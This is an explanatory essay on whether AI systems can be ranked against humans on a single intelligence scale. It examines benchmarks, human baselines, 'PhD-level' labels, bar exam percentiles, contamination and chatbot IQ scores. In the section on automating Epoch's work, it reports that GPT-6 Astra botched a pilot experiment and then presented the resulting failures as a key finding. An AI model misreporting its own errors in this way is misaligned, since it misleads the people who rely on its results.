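# Can a single intelligence scale rank AI systems against humans?

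## What a ranking of minds on one scale requires

Researchers, companies and journalists often rank AI systems against people, saying that a system performs at the level of a child, an undergraduate or a PhD, or that it is above or below "human level". People make the same kind of comparison when they debate artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with competing definitions that usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Anyone who ranks systems this way assumes a single scale that gives every system one number, so that any two can be put in order. People have used such a scale, the IQ score, to rank one another for about a century. It is much less clear that one scale can rank both people and machines, because current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

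OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, did better than people on most levels of one test and worse than people on another. The first test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. An average, untrained person can solve all of them, according to Metz's *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes an announcement by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. A month later, the AI company Elorian published 522 questions about photographs and short video clips, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people got 93.1% of them right and GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, the best result of any model in the comparison. One question shows a striped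 flag on a pole and asks which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is "toward the camera", but GPT-6 Astra answered "from right to left" on all three attempts.

Ranking an AI system above or below a person is difficult partly because neither side of the comparison is as well defined as it looks. The 93.1% is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Depending on the comparison, "the human" may mean untrained members of the public, specialists or a company's own staff, and a score above one group's may be well below another's.

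The machine's score depends on choices too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model, which here lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. If changing the harness can move a score by 37 points, better software might also close much of the 40-point gap on the visual questions. More thinking time alone does not seem to be enough, since *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), the paper behind the visual test, reports the 53.6% at maximum reasoning effort.

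### Full and partial rankings

Suppose, though, that every score were beyond dispute. There would still be a problem of logic.

In a full ranking, such as ranking people by height, any two things are either ordered or tied. In a partial ranking, some pairs are neither. For example, a tenant who cares about rent and size will rank one flat above another if it is both cheaper and larger. If it is cheaper but smaller, the tenant can't rank the two until they decide how much a square metre is worth.

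Dominance is the part of a ranking that needs no such decision. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. For example, suppose a human scores 50 in mathematics and 50 in visual judgment, system A scores 80 and 60, and system B scores 95 and 20. A dominates the human, but dominance does not rank B against either of them, because B is better at mathematics and worse at visual judgment.

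To get a full ranking out of these numbers, someone has to choose weights. Let w be the share of the weight on mathematics, so that visual judgment gets 1 − w. The weighted averages are then:

- human: 50w + 50(1 − w) = 50
- system A: 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w
- system B: 95w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 75w

A's average never falls below 60, so A outranks the human under any weights. B's average exceeds the human's 50 only if mathematics carries more than 40% of the weight, and it exceeds A's only if mathematics carries more than 8/11, or about 73%.

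| Weight on mathematics | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| below 40% | A, human, B |
| 40% to 73% | A, B, human |
| above 73% | B, A, human |

The human never outranks A in this table, which counts against the critics' claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning at all. But B can rank first or last, and B's own characteristics don't determine which.

Equal weights look like the neutral choice. They put B ahead of the human, by 57.5 to 50. Now suppose the testers replace some of the hardest visual questions with easier ones, which the human and A can mostly answer and B mostly cannot, so that the visual scores become 80 for the human, 90 for A and 25 for B. Nobody's abilities have changed, and the order on the visual test is what it was. Yet equal weights now put the human ahead of B, by 65 to 60. The weights were never really equal in any deep sense, since their effect depends on how many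 points a given difference in skill happens to be worth. Dominance uses only the order within each test, and A is still above the human. (There are other ways to combine scores than a weighted average, some of them much harsher on a weak spot, but they all need a decision of this sort.)

The drawback of dominance is that it can rank fewer pairs of systems as the list of abilities grows. Suppose two systems have unrelated abilities, and each is equally likely to be better at any given one. With two abilities, the chance that one system dominates the other is 1 in 2. With four it is 1 in 8, and with ten it is 1 in 512, so any long and varied list of abilities will leave most such pairs unranked.

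Two AI systems can each be better than the other at something, just as an AI system and a person can. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index by subject and finds that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone who wants a programmer could reasonably rank Fable 5.1 first, despite its lower overall score.

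### Why one number works tolerably for people

If abilities always rose and fell together, one of any two minds would be better at everything, or the two would tie, so every weighting of the abilities would give the same order. Human abilities do not always rise and fall together, but they come close enough for a single number to be useful.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests that seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. Psychologists summarize these correlations with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) reviews evidence that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of human test scores and strongly predicts educational attainment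 and job performance. It also cites a finding relevant to the problem of weights: when psychologists independently build test batteries from ostensibly different abilities, the resulting g factors correlate at more than 0.95. The choice of battery therefore hardly changes which people rank highest.

A single score summarizes a person's abilities only tolerably well. If g accounts for about half the variance, two people with the same IQ can have quite different strengths. Psychologists allow for this by placing broad abilities and then narrow ones beneath g, as in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

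Krakauer separates g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from the theory that a single capacity in the head causes it. Other explanations need no such capacity. Each test may draw on a large sample of small mental processes, and the samples may overlap. Or abilities may help one another grow during childhood, as when better reading makes it easier to learn everything else. Either way, the scores would correlate, and g would be a summary of the whole system rather than a cause of the scores.

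People can mostly be ranked without settling this dispute, but it matters much more for machines. If one underlying capacity produced the correlations, a machine might have more or less of it than a person, and it would make sense to ask how much. If the correlations come from the way human children develop, a machine may have nothing equivalent.

Another limit is that g describes how people differ from one another. An ability that nearly everyone has contributes almost nothing to g, because it varies too little to correlate with anything. For example, almost any adult can tell which way a flag is blowing, so a test of this would be useless for ranking adults, and IQ tests don't include it. People seldom notice this limit because it doesn't matter when comparing humans, but a machine can do superbly on everything that separates a clever person from a dull one and still lack an ability that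 both of them have.

### Jagged profiles, and why machines may differ

The usual word for the uneven abilities of AI is "jagged". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight co-authors wrote in September 2023 of a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted about "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, one of the 2023 co-authors, replied within minutes with a link to their paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across the term before.

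A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. This definition uses human performance as the standard, as Karpathy did when he said that things work extremely well or fail catastrophically "by human standards". If a machine were the standard, people would have the jagged profile, because they would be very bad at long multiplication and unusually good with flags. In a passage that Metz quotes, Karpathy described people as distinctive because their abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

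Abilities that tend to occur together in people need not do so in machines. A child who multiplies large numbers quickly is probably good at other schoolwork too, but a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any child and can do only arithmetic. Language models are far broader than calculators, but their developers can still raise one ability without raising the rest. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer, works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but less well in creative writing or philosophy.

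In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that tests made for humans rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test taker has not memorized large portions of the internet. When such an assumption fails, a score may not predict what it predicts in people.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the variation in language models' scores a single factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, more than the general factor, g, usually does in people. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks the leading component fell from 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, though that last group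 had only four models.

The 75% is weaker evidence for a single scale than it first appears because, as Krakauer points out, models are not a sample from a natural population. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so early models score low on every test and later ones score high, and that alone would make the scores correlate. The models' training data also overlap, and companies optimize for the benchmarks they know about.

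Even a real general factor among models would only rank models against each other, without showing where people belong on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models on the visual questions, as its overall strength would suggest, but it still scored 40 points below people. Models and people could each have a strong general factor and still fit badly on a common scale.

Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. In April 2026 Metz reported that the leading AI systems had mastered none of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra came out five months later. The failures that remain on easy tasks are often failures of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on every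 run of every variant in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He thinks the jaggedness has moved and now lies in taste and judgment. The model rebuilt a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website, without major errors that he could find, but the first version was joyless and the model did not detect this. This is one user's experience, and he says it can be hard to tell a weakness in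 the AI from a poor instruction.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's regular work by the standards the group applies to its employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. The 65% slightly understates the models' performance, because the team had dropped a charting task that Fable 5.1 could already do acceptably most of the time. Newer models were available by November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

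## "PhD-level" and other educational labels

The simplest way to rank an AI system against people is to name a stage of schooling. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said at Dartmouth College that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was perhaps at toddler level and that its successor, GPT-4, was more like a smart high-schooler. According to Digital Trends, she expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that when asked how soon, she answered "a year and a half, let's say".

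In the same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar comparison in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of AGI. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He and Murati agreed about GPT-4, but the ages they matched to GPT-3 differed by several years. No agreed test assigns a model to a school year, so there was no way to tell which of them was right.

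The stages also probably don't belong to one scale, because the lower ones reflect general development and the top ones reflect specialisation. A toddler becomes a high-schooler largely by growing up, but a high-schooler becomes a doctor of chemistry by studying chemistry for years, and may finish knowing less law than a second-year law student.

Murati's phrase "for specific tasks" allowed for this, but people repeating her claim did not always include it. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the engineering school's own report of the talk, kept the phrase. A post on X that Digital Trends reproduces says only that the next generation "will be PhD-level".

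Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped the restriction to specific tasks when he launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, quotes him as offering "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". This is a far stronger claim than Murati's, which could be true of a model that was hopeless outside those tasks. A single weak field would refute Altman's. The company's written statements were more careful. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence", and in a separate account of the model's use in science it wrote that GPT-5 could assist researchers under expert oversight, but warned that the model sometimes made up citations and plausible-looking proofs.

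By 2026 OpenAI was also using labels from the workplace. It published *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) in January, and in September it announced that it had an "automated research intern".

### What GPQA Diamond measures

In September 2024, OpenAI compared its new o1 model with people who have PhDs, using scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

*GPQA* stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right,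 or 74% excluding errors they identified in hindsight. The Diamond set contains 198 of these questions, chosen because two independent experts answered them correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

The 65% figure is the wrong human baseline for Diamond. It comes from a wider set of questions, and the makers picked the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% as the PhD score on the 198 Diamond questions. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, which documents a software package that runs the Diamond set, also cites the figure.

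OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a Nature article excerpted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and o1 scored 78%. Much of o1's lead came from physics, where its single-attempt accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The post compares o1 with the experts only on the full set of questions, so it doesn't show whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

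The comparison was unfair to the model in one respect. The human experts in GPQA answered questions in their own fields, so their overall score combines the work of specialists in different subjects. Suppose a physicist gets 65% in physics and does no better than the skilled non-experts, 34%, in biology and chemistry. With equal numbers of questions in each subject, the physicist averages about 44%. Very few people with a doctorate could match the specialists' combined score alone, and o1's scientific knowledge was already much broader than that of any ordinary PhD holder.

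GPT-6 Astra now has the highest score on the test in Artificial Analysis' results, at 96.3%, which means that it missed about seven of the 198 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 95.3%, missed about nine. A difference of two questions is too small to rank the models by, and some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models (*GPQA Diamond*), and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index in September because it was "saturated", meaning that the top models all score near the maximum. On this evidence the best models know more science than PhDs do, but the test can no longer measure how much more.

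### What else a doctorate certifies

A doctorate shows that its holder knows a field, can follow current research, has worked on a problem for years, and has produced an original result. A person must meet all of these requirements to earn the degree, but a model might meet any one of them without the others.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, thought the ability to read research was the fairest standard for Altman's claim. Facts are easy to look up, he reasoned, so a PhD-level system should be able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he proposed the oral exam that many doctoral programmes use, in which students answer questions about papers they have read from a list. He tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest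 routes. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not. He found the answers more technical than he wanted and thought a good student might try harder to understand the idea intuitively, but he judged that GPT-5 would probably have passed.

One reader of the post replied that an oral exam works for people because they can't remember a great deal without understanding it. A machine that can remember almost anything might pass from memory instead. This is a fair objection to treating the exam as proof of understanding, but it matters less to someone who just wants a paper explained, as long as the explanation is right.

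Sustained research is harder to test, and models have done worse at it. OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark has one set of olympiad-style problems and another of research tasks. The earlier model GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the problems and 25% on the research tasks. Both sets were meant for experts, but the gap also depends on how hard the designers made each set, so it doesn't show that research was exactly three times as hard for the model. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise reports that frontier agents do poorly at open-ended research, though it doesn't settle whether this will slow AI progress.

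AI systems have advanced most in producing original results. Fortnow wrote in September 2025 that he had been unable to get a language model to make real progress on open questions, and had seen few others succeed. He concluded that such models might have PhD-level expertise but could not replace the students who do the research. In 2026, however, AI systems settled famous open problems. OpenAI alone lists new results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires).

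A doctoral thesis in mathematics has to contain something new and correct, but it does not have to answer a question that defeated specialists for decades, and hardly any thesis does. The label "PhD-level" therefore greatly understates AI's best mathematical work today.

Mathematics is a favourable case because the question is stated in advance and a computer can often check the proof. In experimental work, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill they call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) tries to measure this skill in machines, using a much more demanding human baseline than GPQA did. The study recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and the same AI model to write their code, but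 they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. The human score for each task is the score of the best attempt.

Any such label depends heavily on whether the system is compared with the average expert or the better of two. A system may beat the former but lose to the latter, so the same performance could be "above PhD level" by GPQA's method and below it by *TasteVal*'s.

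### The critics' case a year later

In September 2025, a month after the launch of GPT-5, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis called the talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. According to Tangermann, Hassabis said that current systems had some PhD-level capabilities but were not capable in general, and that they could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics or simple counting if a question was phrased a certain way. He also thought they could not spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another, as great scientists do. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, and Tangermann notes that Google's own models had similar faults, but neither fact makes the argument wrong.

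"Some capabilities that are PhD level" is very close to what Murati had predicted, so Hassabis's real quarrel was with Altman's "in anything". On that he still seems to be right, since even the leading models in Kelly and colleagues' test were inconsistent on elementary questions. The remark about great scientists has aged less well. It set a strange standard to begin with, since most people with doctorates are not great scientists, and it is hard to hold on to after a year in which AI answered questions that great mathematicians could not. (Solving a hard problem need not involve borrowing an idea from another subject, so Hassabis could still be right about that particular skill.)

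The biologist Claus Wilke makes a different complaint, quoted on the data visualisation website FlowingData. He thinks a doctorate takes tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence, and he grants that AI models presumably have tenacity for as long as someone pays for the computing. But in his view they can't reason and reflect on themselves, or build an accurate mental model of their topic and keep it up to date. Above all, they can't handle situations that few people have met or written about.

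The mathematical results are strong evidence against that last point, at least for mathematics, because nobody had written down the answers. Wilke's worry about self-reflection holds up better. Supervisors spend years teaching students to check whether a failure was their own fault, and GPT-6 Astra didn't do this when it botched its pilot experiment for Epoch AI. One bad experiment can't show how common such failures are, and human students make the same mistake.

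### What the label is good for

The best argument for "PhD-level" is that it gives the public some idea of what to ask these systems. A score of "96.3% on GPQA Diamond" doesn't help someone with a question about a drug interaction, but nearly everyone has some notion of what a person with a doctorate could explain to them. Another reader of Fortnow's post wrote that in any 30-minute conversation, GPT-5 and its rival Claude seemed as insightful and skilled as any good PhD student, but that they lacked the ability to stay with one problem for months. As a guide to what to ask in half an hour, the label was about right in 2025 and is probably too modest now.

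The "PhD-level" label is a much worse guide to what can go wrong. People learn to count long before they earn a doctorate, so someone who hears "PhD-level" will sensibly assume that the system can handle easy tasks. That inference fails when a system has a jagged profile of abilities. GPT-6 Astra missed only seven questions on GPQA Diamond, but it could not tell which way the flag was blowing. Murati's qualifier "for specific tasks" avoids the false inference, but the public needs to know which tasks she meant, and the label doesn't list them.

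FlowingData adds that most people would not enjoy a real PhD-level assistant, because it would answer a question with more questions and come back five to seven years later with an uncertain result. The site suggests that people want a diligent intern instead.

### The research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building what it calls an automated research "intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

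This label is better than "PhD-level" in one way, because it describes a working arrangement in which somebody else chooses the task and checks the result. OpenAI's data fit that description. The company sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

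"Intern" is an odd measure of ability, though, because few human interns could finish a job that takes a skilled researcher several days, however long they had. People who work with the same system can also disagree about whether the label fits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a survey from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. METR finds such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of how much faster research is going.

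OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages compare the agents with earlier agents, but judging the "intern" title would require knowing how often a human intern would have finished the same work unaided, which the figures don't show.

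The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

One job title covers both figures, and a manager who knew only the title could make a serious mistake by giving an agent the serving code. An overall success rate would not help much, because it depends on the mix of jobs. If two-thirds of an agent's jobs were monitoring and one-third serving code, it would succeed at 61% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed at 43%, though its ability at each kind of job would be the same. The overall rate would also rise when a sensible manager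 stopped assigning it serving code, as would probably happen soon. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents since March, so some of the rise it reports from 23% to 46% may reflect different assignments rather than better agents.

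## Human exam percentiles and IQ scores

An exam allows a more exact comparison than a school label because people have taken the same test and examiners have their scores. To calculate a machine's percentile, someone gives it the test, scores its answers, chooses a reference group and finds the share of that group whose scores it equals or beats. The choice of group usually gets the least attention, but it greatly changed the result in the best-known case, GPT-4's bar exam.

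### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers", compared with 213 for the previous model, GPT-3.5, which was around the bottom 10%. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. People get 12 hours to finish the exam, while GPT-4 took six minutes, according to Alexander (2024) in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. The percentile doesn't measure speed.

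In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of OpenAI's top 10% figure. OpenAI cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

February bar exam candidates are an unusually weak group, because most are retaking the exam after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on a July chart.

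Even in July, nearly a quarter of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, took the mean (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. The calculation is then short:

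- GPT-4 is (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 62nd percentile.
- The most common pass mark, 270, is at about the 31st percentile, so 69% of first-timers pass.
- About 62 − 31 = 31% of first-timers pass with a lower score than GPT-4's. As a share of everyone who passes, that is 31 / 69, or 45%.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
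|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th for those who passed, but its results section has 45th, which agrees with the arithmetic.)

The 15th percentile for essays is the least certain figure here. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, treating them all as having failed the exam. Some of them will have passed because of their multiple-choice answers, so the true figure is probably a few points higher. But GPT-4's essay score may be too high. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, and they compared its essays with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would fall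 below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. When Martínez reran the questions, the model answered 75.6% correctly, against 75.7% in the original work. But when he varied the instructions, accuracy ranged from 70.9% with only a request for an answer to 79.5% with worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

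The researchers who ran the original simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, easily holds, since the model scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. Martínez seems right about the percentile, though, because readers who see "top 10% of test takers" will not expect that most of those test takers had already failed once.

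The right row of the table depends on the comparison being made. The last row is the relevant one for someone choosing between GPT-4 and a licensed lawyer. Someone with no access to a lawyer might instead compare GPT-4 with ordinary adults. Few of them have studied law, so GPT-4 would presumably be near the 99th percentile among them. Even the last row should be interpreted with care, because lawyers have little reason to score far above the pass mark, and many probably stop studying when they expect to clear it.

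The choice of exam matters as much as the choice of group. The same report put GPT-4 at the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, but at the 54th on the writing part. On a school exam in English literature, it placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. This result is a range because the exam has only five grades, so many students share each one.

Percentiles also distort the differences between scores. On the July bar exam chart, going from 280 to 290 points lifts a candidate from the 48th percentile to the 59th, because many people score in that range, while going from 340 to 350 barely changes the percentile. A model whose score rises steadily could therefore appear to improve quickly and then stall. Once a model outscores everyone in the reference group, its percentile can't rise further, so percentiles are a poor way to rank today's strongest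 models in their best subjects.

### Whether the test measures the same thing in a machine

People care about a bar exam score because they take it as evidence of competence in law. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues more generally that a test score is meaningless by itself, and that what matters is what people can infer from it. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

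A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. GPT-4 scored 77% on the theory questions of the Advanced Sommelier exam. A person with that score has probably tasted a great deal of wine, because candidates study theory and tasting together. GPT-4 knows the theory but has never tasted wine, so we can't infer tasting skill from its score as we would from a person's.

Comparing two groups on one test also requires measurement invariance, which means that equally able people have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability). A mathematics test with long word problems in English violates this for native and non-native speakers, because two equally good mathematicians may get different marks depending on how well they read English.

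Nobody has an independent measure of "legal ability" that works for both lawyers and language models, so nobody can check the equation directly. Researchers can still look for signs that it may not hold, such as questions that are easy for people but hard for models. GPT-4 got 10 of 25 questions right on the AMC 12, an American school mathematics contest, but only 5 of 25 on the AMC 10, the easier version for younger students. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The elementary questions that current models get wrong, such as the one about the flag, are much better evidence that what is difficult for people differs from what is difficult for models.

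Developers' own benchmarks often have weak construct validity too. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluate AI capabilities rigorously. Researchers have at least spent decades studying what human exams measure in humans.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or something very close to them. The model's score is then unreliable, like that of a person who read the exam paper the night before.

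OpenAI checked whether exam questions were in GPT-4's training data by searching the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. The search flagged none of the bar exam questions, 39% of the LSAT (law school admission test) questions and both GRE writing prompts. The overlap did not seem to help much. GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged LSAT questions right, compared with 84% of the rest, and GRE writing was one of its weaker results.

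In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this check is far too weak because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with the names and numbers changed. Their best evidence comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on easy problems from different weeks of 2021 and found that it regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

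Such a sudden drop is hard to explain except by memorisation. But OpenAI used recent problems for its published Codeforces result, which was below the 5th percentile, so the finding raises doubts about other tests rather than that one. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the bar exam was probably new too, but according to Martínez, its multiple-choice part used official questions, which he bought from a reseller for his own replication. A paywall makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

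### IQ scores for chatbots

An IQ score expresses a percentile on a different scale. Test makers give a set of puzzles to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit them to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, about one person in seven scores 116 or more, and about one in 120 scores 136 or more.

Testers give a chatbot an IQ by having it answer the puzzles on an IQ test and looking up its score on the human distribution. Jaš (2025) did this with leading models and found that those from the past year often scored in the top tenth of that distribution. Much of the public data comes from the website Tracking AI, which uses a public online test from Mensa Norway and an unpublished "offline" test.

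OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test in 2025 but 116 on an offline test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The 20-point gap could be due to contamination, meaning that Mensa questions appeared in o3's training data, or to a difference in difficulty between the tests.

ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the offline test by July 2026, ahead of Claude 5 Fable on 130. VentureBeat reported in May that two models had tied at 145 on the Mensa test. That is the highest score the test gives, so the tie may only mean that both models had reached the maximum. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 on the same test but about 131 on AI IQ, a new site that makes its own estimates of models' IQs. That difference of about ten points is larger than most of the differences between the leading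 models.

These numbers show that models have become very good at abstract puzzles, including ones they are unlikely to have seen. They don't show that a model is cleverer than 99% of people, because the norms rely on the tendency of human abilities to be correlated, which has to be established separately for machines. ETtoday lists some of what an IQ score leaves out: factual accuracy, tool use, planning over long tasks and performance in real work. A person with an IQ of 136 could also see whether two more books would fit on a shelf, which a model with the same score may not be able to do.

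The rarity of an IQ score among people doesn't carry over to chatbots either. A score of 136 is unusual for a person, but GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and their vision versions all scored exactly 136. Fletcher and Khan (2026) add in *Pathways to AGI* that IQ has always been a contested summary even of human competence, so it was never a very solid basis for comparing people with machines.

### The people in the baseline

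Thousands of people have taken the bar exam and IQ tests, but most AI benchmarks have no such history of human results, so their makers must recruit people and test them. Kevin Wei and co-authors reviewed 115 of these human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims of superhuman performance.

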